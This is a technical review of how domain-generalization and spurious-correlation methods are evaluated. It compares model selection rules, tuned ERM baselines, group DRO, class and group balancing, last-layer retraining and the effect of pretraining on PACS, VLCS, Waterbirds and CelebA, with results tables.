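- **Oracle selection:** Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on 20% of the sketches, about 786 images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark methods, since the test domain is supposed to be unseen. To limit the advantage, they checked only the final model for each choice of settings, with no early stopping.

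*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new settings, data splits and starting weights. For one method on PACS, which has four test domains, that is 20 × 4 × 3 = 240 models, not counting the extra ones for leave-one-domain-out validation. The paper's error bars therefore include chance variation from the search for settings, which most earlier papers had ignored.

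The table shows average accuracy under each rule for four of the methods. Class-conditional DANN trains a network's features so that a second network can't predict from them which domain an image of a given class came from.

| Method | PACS, training-domain | PACS, leave-one-out | PACS, oracle | VLCS, training-domain | VLCS, leave-one-out | VLCS, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
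| CORAL | 86.2% | 82.6% | 87.1% | 78.8% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 76.7% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 82.6% | 78.8% | 85.8% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| Best of all 14 | 86.3% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% | 79.9% |

On PACS, a different method scored highest under each selection rule, and none beat ERM by more than 0.8 points. The choice of rule often mattered more than the choice of method. Class-conditional DANN's PACS score varied by 7 points between rules. Group DRO ranked eleventh of the 14 methods with training-domain validation, second with leave-one-domain-out validation and joint third with oracle selection. Some of this variation is noise, since group DRO's score of 84.4% has a standard error of 0.8 points.

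On VLCS, the best method led ERM by 1.3 to 2.3 points. These gaps are larger than those on PACS, although the best result from 14 noisy comparisons tends to overstate a method's advantage.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM's average over the seven datasets by more than one point under any model selection rule. The one exception in their table is CORAL, which averaged 65.0% to ERM's 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation. They report that no improvement was statistically significant.

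The results are close partly because many of these methods add a penalty to the ERM objective, and a hyperparameter search can set the penalty's weight to nearly zero. The method then behaves almost like ERM.

ERM's success against older published results came partly from careful tuning and partly from using a larger network. With a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50, its PACS score fell from 85.5% to 79.1%. Even with the larger network, ERM didn't beat every published score. Representation self-challenging, which suppresses the features a network relies on most, had a published PACS average of 87.8%, but it got 85.2% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it under their own conditions.

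### What later comparisons found

Other methods can still beat ERM, despite its 2021 result. One of them, SWAD, looks for a solution where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, SWAD scores 88.1% on PACS to ERM's 85.5%, and 79.1% on VLCS to ERM's 77.5%. Those figures come from separate earlier papers, but Yu and colleagues also ran both methods themselves from two other pretrained networks. SWAD led again, by 2.1 and 2.3 points on PACS and by 0.8 and 0.6 on VLCS. The PACS lead looks reliable, but the VLCS leads are about the size of the variation between runs.

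A stronger baseline can also remove a specialised method's lead. Cappio Borlino and colleagues compared ERM with four specialised methods on PACS, using a ResNet-18. With ordinary augmentation, ERM averaged 78.5% and the others between 79.7% and 81.8%. They then trained every method on images redrawn in the style of other training images. ERM rose to 84.3%, while the other four reached only 82% to 84%. Comparing a new method with an old ERM score can therefore mislead, because ERM also improves when it gets the same augmentation.

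The DomainBed figures are still in use. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, a 2026 paper, reports the same PACS averages for ERM, CORAL, Mixup and group DRO as DomainBed did in 2021.

### How much does oracle selection add?

In DomainBed, oracle selection raised ERM's average over seven datasets by about two points. ERM gained 1.2 points on PACS and 0.1 on VLCS. Nearly all of the increase in the average came from two other datasets, one of coloured digits and one of wildlife photographs.

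Some specialised methods gained more from oracle selection on PACS, including group DRO, which gained 2.7 points. Comparisons between methods selected in different ways are therefore misleading. A paper that used oracle selection for group DRO and training-domain validation for ERM would report a 1.6-point lead for group DRO (87.1% against 85.5%). With training-domain validation for both, group DRO trails by 1.1 points.

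Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that researchers label oracle results as such and limit access to the test domain. But Yu and colleagues point out that information about the test domain can leak in earlier, when researchers choose which range of settings to search. If they already know which values work well on sketches, even training-domain validation can't undo that advantage.

Yu's team proposed scoring each trained model on several test domains, so that one choice of settings has to suit them all. PACS and VLCS have too few domains for this, so the team used DomainNet, which has six styles of picture, and NICO++, which has photographs in six kinds of surroundings. They trained on three domains and tested on the other three, then swapped the two groups. The table shows how many more points models scored with oracle selection than with selection on held-out training data.

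| Test domains | Accuracy without oracle | Gain, one test domain at a time | Gain, two at once | Gain, three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 39.94% | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 41.64% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 74.28% | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 76.71% | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

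Using three test domains at once cut the gain by 35% to 79%. Some reduction is almost inevitable. If $\mathrm{acc}_d(h)$ is the accuracy on domain $d$ with settings $h$, then

$$\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K} \mathrm{acc}_d(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K} \max_h \mathrm{acc}_d(h).$$

The left side is the best average from one shared choice of settings, and the right side is the average when each domain gets its own best settings. The two are equal only if the same settings are best in every domain. The experiment therefore measures the size of the reduction on these datasets. In the first and third rows, more than half of the oracle's advantage remained.

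Yu and colleagues also consider selection by worst-group accuracy a form of oracle selection, at least for methods that claim to need no group information. This description fits Waterbirds especially well, because its validation set has the same balance of backgrounds as its test set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* explicitly assumes a labelled validation set drawn from the test distribution. Researchers who select models this way learn how each one performs on a mix of groups that the training data don't have, although they aren't tuning on the test set itself, because the validation images are different from the test images.

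### Selecting by the worst class

Worst-class accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy on any class, needs only class labels. Yang and colleagues tested it as a rule for deciding when to stop training, along with several other rules that use no group labels. For each rule, they measured how far worst-group test accuracy fell below that of an oracle that stopped at the best moment. The table shows these losses for three of the rules, in percentage points. The six datasets in this comparison did not include Waterbirds.

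| Stop at the highest | Loss on CelebA | Average loss on six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 15.0 |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy lost the least on average, but CelebA was its weakest dataset. It can go wrong there because women make up 94% of the blond people in the validation set. A model with 95% accuracy on blond women and 40% on blond men gets 91.7% on the blond class, while a model with 90% on both gets 90%. The rule could therefore select the first model, even though its worst-group accuracy is 50 points lower. In practice the rule does much better than that, probably because correcting for the shortage of blond people in training helps blond men as well as blond women.

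Half of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds validation set are on land, so the same two accuracies would give class scores of 67.5% and 90%, and the rule would choose correctly. This works only because the validation set is balanced by background. If it had the training set's proportions, only 5% of its waterbirds would be on land, and the rule could fail as it can on CelebA.

Even with a good stopping rule, group labels in training can still help. Yang and colleagues found that they can greatly improve methods built to use them, such as group DRO, but don't help ERM or Just Train Twice.

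### Other ways to select without group labels

Another approach is to invent stand-in groups. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) sorts images into clusters and selects the model by its accuracy on these clusters. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) uses a deliberately biased classifier $h$ instead. It groups validation images by their true label $y$ and by the label $b$ that $h$ predicts, then calculates a model's accuracy on each combination. With few classes, the version that works better takes the lowest of these,

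$$\min_{y,\,b}\ \mathrm{acc}\big(f \text{ on } \{i : y_i = y,\ h(x_i) = b\}\big).$$

If $h$ relied only on the background in Waterbirds, these combinations would be the four real groups. If it also relied partly on the bird, the stand-in minority groups would contain only the images it misclassified.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) finds groups by itself. It matches or slightly beats methods with labelled validation data on Waterbirds and gets comparable results on CelebA. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) tested a rule that uses an information measure to choose the strength of an extra training term, considering only models with acceptable validation loss. Compared with simply continuing training, the chosen models gained 2.1 points of average accuracy but lost 12.6 points on the worst group (confidence interval 3.7 to 21.6). The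 paper concludes that aiming for worst-group accuracy requires group labels or a justifiable substitute.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) suggests that group labels for the validation images matter more than accurate group labels for the training images. Its method guesses the training labels while tuning to reduce worst-group validation loss. Poor guesses did not always lead to a similarly large drop in validation performance.

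Even with the right labels, selecting a model by its worst-group score isn't always best. Half of CelebA's validation set contains only 91 blond men, which gives a standard error of about 3 points at 90% accuracy, so a search over many settings can easily pick one that scored well by chance. In experiments with small samples, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning by overall loss was often more reliable than tuning by the worst group's loss. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that, with many groups, selecting by the average of the three worst gave better worst-group test accuracy than selecting by the single worst. Selecting by overall accuracy still causes large losses on CelebA, but when a validation set is small or has many groups, noise in the worst-group score can do more harm than ignoring groups.

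### Is a small labelled validation set realistic?

Researchers often defend these labels as a modest requirement. They argue that people who care about a particular group need some labelled examples to find out whether their model works on it, and that labelling a validation set takes much less work than labelling the training data. CelebA's full validation set is 12% of the size of its training set.

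The defence is reasonable when people already know which attribute misleads the model and have plenty of data. But rare groups make even a small useful set expensive. To find 100 images of a group, which gives a standard error of 3 points at 90% accuracy, someone would have to check about this many images:

| Group | Checking random images | Checking only the right class |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 8,600 | 2,000 |
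| Blond men | 11,700 | 1,750 |

These figures use the training set's proportions. At those proportions, finding 133 waterbirds on land, the number in the standard validation set, would mean searching about 11,400 random images, more than twice as many as the training set contains.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used small datasets in which the misleading cue was as strong in the validation set as in training, which might happen with medical images. The validation sets had so few minority examples that model selection became unreliable. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced the model, but this worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

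If a labelled validation set is available, the comparison should also include methods that train on those labels. LaBonte and colleagues report results for three methods that adjust the last layer using half of the validation set. Each uses a different number of group labels.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | None | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 2.8 |
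| SELF | Half of the validation set | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Group-balanced last-layer retraining (DFR) | All of the validation set | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 1.1 |

On Waterbirds the three methods score almost the same. The balanced backgrounds are a likely reason, since even the method without group labels retrains on a set where half of the waterbirds are on land. On CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the training set, scores rise with the number of group labels. The methods also differ in other ways, so the labels may not account for the whole 13-point gap. Still, CelebA is the better guide to how much group labels help in practice, because its validation set is more typical.

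## Do specialised methods beat simple baselines on Waterbirds and CelebA?

Group DRO beats ERM on the worst Waterbirds group by 79 percentage points in one published comparison and by less than 2 in another. Group DRO scores about the same in both, but ERM gets 6.7% in the first and 85.5% in the second. The apparent gain from a specialised method therefore depends heavily on how researchers train the baseline.

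### Why regularization helped group DRO and hurt ERM

Sagawa and colleagues trained both methods in three ways. The first used default settings, with 300 passes through the Waterbirds training set and 50 through CelebA's. The second increased the penalty on large weights by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA. The third kept the default penalty but stopped after one pass. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

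| Dataset | Settings | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | One pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Default | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
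| CelebA | One pass | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

With default settings, the network can fit every training image, so neither method has to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. With a strong penalty or a short training run, the network can no longer fit them all, and the two methods misclassify different images. Under the strong penalty, ERM misclassified 36 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Those errors lowered its average training accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points, so optimising for the average did little to correct them. Group DRO continues to prioritise its worst group and makes more errors on the others.

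Regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. On the worst Waterbirds group, group DRO's accuracy fell 23 points from training to test with default settings and 13 points with the strong penalty. A narrower gap does not help ERM, because its training accuracy on that group is already low.

Under default settings, group DRO beat the baseline's worst-group test accuracy by 17 points on Waterbirds but did not improve on it on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues say that group DRO brought no improvement under these settings, which is true only of CelebA.

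The one-pass ERM model is a poor baseline because nobody would choose those settings for ERM. In a larger search, Sagawa and colleagues picked the penalty and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. ERM then reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. They also tried a simple method, sampling every group equally often. It reached 88.0% and 83.3%, closing more than 85% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on both datasets.

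### The spread of ERM baselines

Later papers report widely different results for ERM on the same Waterbirds images. Three of them also examine why ERM fails on the worst group: *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) and *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024). The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for papers that list both ERM and group DRO.

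| Source | Year | ERM | Group DRO | Lead of group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, larger search | 2019 | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 2021 | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 2022 | 74.9% | 91.4% (copied) | 16.5 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | 2022 | 68.8% | 90.6% | 21.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2023 | 69.1% | 78.6% | 9.5 |
| Seo and Han | 2024 | 76.3% | 88.0% | 11.7 |
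| Jo and colleagues | 2025 | 62.6% | 90.6% | 28.0 |

Apart from Yang and colleagues' result, group DRO stays between 87% and 91%, while ERM ranges from 63% to 86%. ERM has not improved over time, and its 2025 figure is the lowest in the table. On CelebA, ERM gets 36% in Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiments and 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. Group DRO leads ERM by 7 points in the latter, compared with the 41 points that Sagawa's team found.

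Tuning probably explains most of the spread. Idrissi and colleagues searched over learning rate, batch size, weight penalty and stopping point, and chose the settings with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Their best ERM model for Waterbirds used batches of only 4 images and about 257 passes through the data. Izmailov and colleagues used the same settings for all their image datasets and did not tune ERM for worst-group accuracy.

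Small changes in training settings can greatly affect ERM's worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM on Waterbirds with eight combinations of settings, and its worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. At one penalty strength, turning off random crops and flips raised it from 24.1% to 66.4%, while average accuracy rose by less than 3 points.

A new method that scores 90% on Waterbirds therefore beats ERM by either 27 points or 4.5 points, depending on which published baseline it is compared with. The stronger baseline required a large search and a validation set with group labels, so it is the right comparison for methods that also use both.

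### Where the copied numbers come from

Many results tables combine new experiments with scores from older papers. Kirichenko and colleagues ran ERM themselves but took the scores for group DRO from Sagawa's team and those for subsampling by group from Idrissi's team. In the combined table, subsampling appears to beat ERM by 39 points on CelebA (85.6% against 46.9%). In the Idrissi team's own experiments, ERM scored 79.7%, so subsampling led by 6 points.

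The choice of source can also make a simple method look weak. LaBonte and colleagues list class reweighting at 74.5% on Waterbirds and credit both Idrissi's and Izmailov's teams. Idrissi's team reported 86.1%, so the 74.5% must come from Izmailov's. Yet the Just Train Twice scores in the same table, 85.6% on Waterbirds and 75.6% on CelebA, are from Idrissi's team. A reader would conclude that Just Train Twice beats class reweighting by 11 points on Waterbirds, but the two scored about the same in Idrissi's study, the only one of these that ran both.

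Jo and colleagues report last-layer retraining scores of 90.2 ± 0.8% on Waterbirds and 80.7 ± 2.4% on CelebA. These match, including the error margins, the scores of a variant Kirichenko and colleagues tested that retrains the last layer on training images. Their main version, which retrains it on validation images, scored 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Jo's team had a fair reason to use the weaker variant, since the main version trains on data that most other methods use only for tuning, but the weaker variant's CelebA score understates what last-layer retraining can do.

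### Balancing the data

Idrissi and colleagues tested whether methods like group DRO are needed. They compared ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO with four ways of balancing the data: subsampling or reweighting, each by class or by group.

For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. With seven methods and four datasets, that makes 7,000 training runs. Two of the datasets contain text. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are the misleading cue. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the misleading cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

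| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
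| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the methods that train without group labels, or among the three that train with them. Just Train Twice did no better than a well-tuned ERM model on either dataset, and group DRO did no better than simple balancing by group. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similarly found that ERM did about as well as specialised methods on PACS and VLCS.

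Subsampling by group was also the fastest method, taking about 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. It depended least on early stopping or a strong weight penalty, losing 1.5 points on average without them, while group DRO lost 10.3 and group reweighting 12. Weighting the training images can have little effect once a network fits all of them, whereas subsampling changes which images it trains on.

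All seven methods needed group labels on the validation set to choose a model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, the mean worst-group score fell by between 10.4 points (group subsampling) and 24.4 points (class subsampling). Group DRO fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ERM achieved with group labels only in the validation set. They take this as evidence that group labels matter most for model selection. Group labels in training still helped, since the best method that used them scored 4.3 points higher on average than the best that didn't.

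### Why class balancing can help so much on CelebA

Class balancing uses no information about gender, yet it can greatly improve accuracy on blond men. Suppose an ERM model gives a person a probability $p$ of being blond. Reweighting the classes multiplies the odds of "blond" by the ratio of the class sizes, $s$, so the model now predicts "blond" when

$$s\,p > 1-p, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

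In CelebA, $s = 138{,}503 / 24{,}267 = 5.7$, which lowers the threshold from 50% to 15%. Every blond man whose predicted probability of being blond was between 15% and 50% is now classified correctly. The model may still rely on gender as much as before.

Waterbirds has two minority groups that need opposite corrections. Lowering the threshold for "waterbird" helps with waterbirds on land but makes the model misclassify more landbirds on water. Seo and Han's results fit this explanation. Class reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 70.6% on CelebA, where they used the smaller ResNet-18, but left it at 76% on Waterbirds.

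The calculation assumes that the model's scores are real probabilities, which is doubtful for a network that fits every training image. Chaudhuri and colleagues offer a different explanation for such networks. They study a linear classifier that separates the two classes perfectly and places its boundary midway between their closest points. A larger class usually has more extreme points, which push the boundary towards the smaller class. If both classes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and they contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples with $n_1 > n_2$, the boundary moves towards the smaller class by about

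$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{2\ln n_1} - \sqrt{2\ln n_2}\right).$$

Dropping examples until $n_1 = n_2$ brings the boundary back to the middle. If the data have a sharp limit instead of tails, as in a uniform distribution, the boundary hardly moves and dropping examples doesn't help. With CelebA's class sizes, the formula gives a shift of only 0.19 standard deviations. The theory explains the direction of the error well, but a shift that small is unlikely to account for a gain of 36 points.

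The benefit also depends on the baseline. Class reweighting added 36 points on CelebA for Seo and Han but only 3 for Idrissi and colleagues, whose ERM model already scored 79.7%. Careful tuning and class balancing seem to fix much of the same problem.

### Does ERM already learn the right features?

Last-layer retraining can show whether ERM fails on the worst group because of its features or its final layer. Kirichenko and colleagues drew a group-balanced sample from the validation set and fitted a logistic regression to the ERM network's features. They repeated this ten times with new samples and averaged the weights.

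Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The quality of the original classifier made little difference: across the eight Waterbirds settings, ERM scored between 24.1% and 76.5%, while the refitted models scored between 88.0% and 93.1%. Most of the variation in the ERM baseline therefore comes from the last layer.

They also found that the network handles bird and background almost independently. When they ran the model on each bird without its background and on each background without its bird, the two scores added up to roughly the score for the complete picture. A new last layer can therefore reduce the background's share of the score without harming recognition of the bird.

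In a harder test, Kirichenko and colleagues removed every minority-group image before training the network. ERM's worst-group accuracy was then 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Refitting the last layer on a balanced sample of the training data, including the removed minority images, raised these to 89.9% and 89.0%. The CelebA result was higher than the 80.7% they got when the network had also been trained on those images. A network's features for images it has memorised differ from its features for new ones, so a last layer fitted to memorised images works less well on new ones.

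Izmailov and colleagues also retrained the last layer of group DRO models. On Waterbirds, retraining raised ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, no method that reweighted groups or classes or used group DRO produced features that beat ERM's by more than 1 or 2 points. Retraining the last layer didn't improve the best group DRO models on most datasets, so those layers were probably already close to optimal. Most of group DRO's advantage seems to come from using the features better rather than learning better ones.

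Their results also help explain the effect of regularization. On CelebA, ERM with no weight penalty had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM with any of the penalties they tried, but it had the highest after they refitted the last layer. In that case, the penalty had improved the last layer without improving the features.

Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced each image's 2,048 features to the four combinations that varied most. Using only these four, a last layer fitted to balanced data still got 89% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 83% on the worst CelebA group, about the same as with all the features.

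These results don't prove that ERM learned everything during training, since the network already had features from ImageNet. The main version of last-layer retraining also has an advantage over group DRO because it trains on validation images. The extra balanced data are clearly valuable in themselves, since Kirichenko and colleagues got 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA by fine-tuning the whole pretrained network on balanced validation images alone.

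Part of the gain requires neither extra data nor group labels. LaBonte and colleagues split the training set in two, trained an ERM network on one part, and retrained its last layer on the other with the classes balanced. In experiments that included text datasets, this improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced ERM on all the data. The groups were equally unbalanced in both parts, and the researchers describe the improvement as unexplained.

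Some researchers dispute that the last layer is the whole problem. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They agree that it can improve worst-group accuracy, but found that the retrained model was still susceptible to spurious correlations. A model can score well on the worst group while still relying somewhat on the misleading cue, as long as the cue rarely decides the answer.

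*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) gives a theoretical argument for changing how the whole network is trained. It proves that, in a two-layer network, ERM quickly learns the spurious feature but barely learns the real one. If the real feature is missing, a new last layer cannot recover it. This proof need not conflict with the Waterbirds measurements, because a pretrained ResNet-50 already has useful features when training begins. The argument is likely to matter more for small networks trained from scratch.

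### Rescaling the scores of a trained model

Seo and Han leave the network unchanged, including its last layer. They multiply each class's score by its own constant and predict the class with the highest result. With two classes, this only moves the threshold, as class balancing does, but they choose the factor $s$ to maximise worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The search takes seconds, and varying $s$ shows the whole trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy.

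The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after scaling. The CelebA results are for a ResNet-18 and the Waterbirds results for a ResNet-50.

| Method | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 82.8% | 76.3% | 81.6% |
| Class reweighting | 70.6% | 82.7% | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.1% | 82.9% | | |
| Group reweighting | 88.6% | 90.0% | 86.1% | 89.3% |
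| Group subsampling | 87.8% | 88.3% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 89.7% | 88.0% | 89.1% |

On CelebA, scaling gained ERM 48 points and lowered its average accuracy by about 3 points. Just Train Twice had been 41 points ahead of ERM, but the two were level after scaling. Just Train Twice's advantage had come from a different position on the trade-off, and it gave up more average accuracy for that position, with an average of only 89.8% before scaling.

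Methods that use group labels in training kept a lead over ERM. After scaling, group DRO was ahead by 7 points on CelebA and 7.5 on Waterbirds. The CelebA test set has 180 images of blond men, so the lead there is about two standard errors, but the Waterbirds lead is too large to attribute to the choice of test images.

A single threshold can't correct both Waterbirds minority groups, so Seo and Han also tried using several. They sorted the validation images into 20 clusters by their features and chose a separate factor for each. ERM then reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, while group DRO with the same treatment reached 90.8% and 90.0%. The clusters presumably separate many land backgrounds from water ones, so the correction can differ between them.

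Scaling still needs group labels to choose the factors. A 1% sample of CelebA's validation set contains about two blond men on average. With a sample of that size, the single-factor version averaged 79.2% over three runs, but with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the cluster version fell to 60.4%. Seo and Han acknowledge that scaling doesn't remove a network's bias, and they suspect that many specialised training methods don't either.

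### What remains for specialised methods

The evidence is weakest for methods that train without group labels. Just Train Twice did not beat the tuned ERM model of Idrissi and colleagues or the rescaled one of Seo and Han. Newer methods, such as Correct-n-Contrast, may do better. It finds minority examples in much the same way as Just Train Twice, then trains the network to learn features that depend less on the misleading cue. Kirichenko and colleagues list its published scores as 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, above the tuned ERM scores of 85.5% and 79.7%. But those scores come from separate experiments, and a fair test would give both methods the same hyperparameter search.

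Using group labels in training improves results, especially on CelebA, but group DRO isn't the only way to get that improvement. Balancing by group comes within about 3 points of group DRO on both datasets, and sometimes scores higher, in experiments by Idrissi's team and by Seo and Han. Group DRO can fairly be said to get reliably close to the best result on these two datasets. Its five best settings on CelebA all scored between 86.7% and 87.4% in Idrissi's search, while the five best for ERM on Waterbirds ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%.

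Sagawa and colleagues argue that group DRO can find solutions that no fixed weighting can. If the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley, the group DRO solution is also optimal for weighted training with some set of weights. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and for the non-convex case they give a small counterexample with two training examples and one adjustable parameter. At one value of the parameter, the larger of the two losses is 0.6. Minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a different value, where the larger loss is 1.0. Even when good weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

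The best practical support for this argument comes from MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 77.7% and sampling the groups equally reached only 64.8%. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar gap, with 78.0% for group DRO and 69.6% for their best balancing method. They suggest that balancing is too blunt when the cue is mild. Only 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs contain one of the negation words, yet cutting every group to the size of the smallest would discard 96% of the data. Group DRO can instead raise a group's weight by only as much as its loss requires. On Waterbirds, where the background matches the label in 95% of the training images, balancing works just as well as group DRO.

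## How much of the score comes from pretraining?

Without pretraining, networks do poorly on PACS and VLCS. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on three domains at a time. It averaged 36.3% on PACS and 55.2% on VLCS. Always answering "person" would get 17.3% and 47.7%. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet gets about 85% and 77% with ERM.

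Pretraining may already cover the "unseen" domain. ImageNet includes many photographs of dogs, elephants and guitars. A network pretrained on ImageNet and tested on PACS photos has therefore already trained on over a million other photos, some labelled with the same kinds of object. Its accuracy on photos is weak evidence that it could have learned to recognise these objects from paintings, cartoons and sketches alone.

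*Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats the use of a pretrained model as information leakage, because the model carries information from its whole pretraining dataset. The textbook also describes a case where leakage is harmless. A face-recognition system trained on everyone in the world would never encounter an unfamiliar person, and its users would be happy with that. Leakage is a problem when researchers use the score to compare how well training methods generalize from three domains to a fourth.

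Albuquerque, Naik and colleagues raised this objection to both datasets in *Improving out-of-distribution generalization via multi-task self-supervised pretraining* (2020). They trained AlexNet from random weights and from weights pretrained on ImageNet's labels. The table shows accuracy on each held-out domain.

| Test domain | Random start | ImageNet start | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 74.1% | 95.5% | 21.5 |
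| PACS photos | 70.1% | 87.2% | 17.1 |
| PACS art | 45.2% | 61.7% | 16.5 |
| VOC 2007 | 51.1% | 64.1% | 12.9 |
| PACS cartoons | 53.6% | 64.9% | 11.3 |
| SUN09 | 55.0% | 62.4% | 7.4 |
| PACS sketches | 53.5% | 55.6% | 2.1 |
| LabelMe | 59.2% | 60.7% | 1.5 |

Pretraining helped most on the two domains that look most like ImageNet and hardly at all on sketches and LabelMe. All the scores are somewhat inflated because the team reported the best accuracy reached on the test domain. Their randomly initialized network also scored much higher on PACS than the ResNet-50 above (55.6% against 36.3%), so the exact share of a score that comes from pretraining depends on the network and how long it trains.

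### Linear probing against fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues looked for the leakage by comparing two ways of using a pretrained ResNet-50. Linear probing trains only the last layer, so it relies on the pretrained features. Fine-tuning trains the whole network and can learn new features from the three training domains. They repeated the comparison with MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method that pretrains on images without using labels.

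| Test domain | Labels: linear probing | Labels: fine-tuning | MoCo-v2: linear probing | MoCo-v2: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS photos | 97.7% | 97.4% | 91.9% | 95.4% |
| PACS art | 71.8% | 86.1% | 70.0% | 84.8% |
| PACS cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% | 51.0% | 79.5% |
| PACS sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% | 32.7% | 76.7% |
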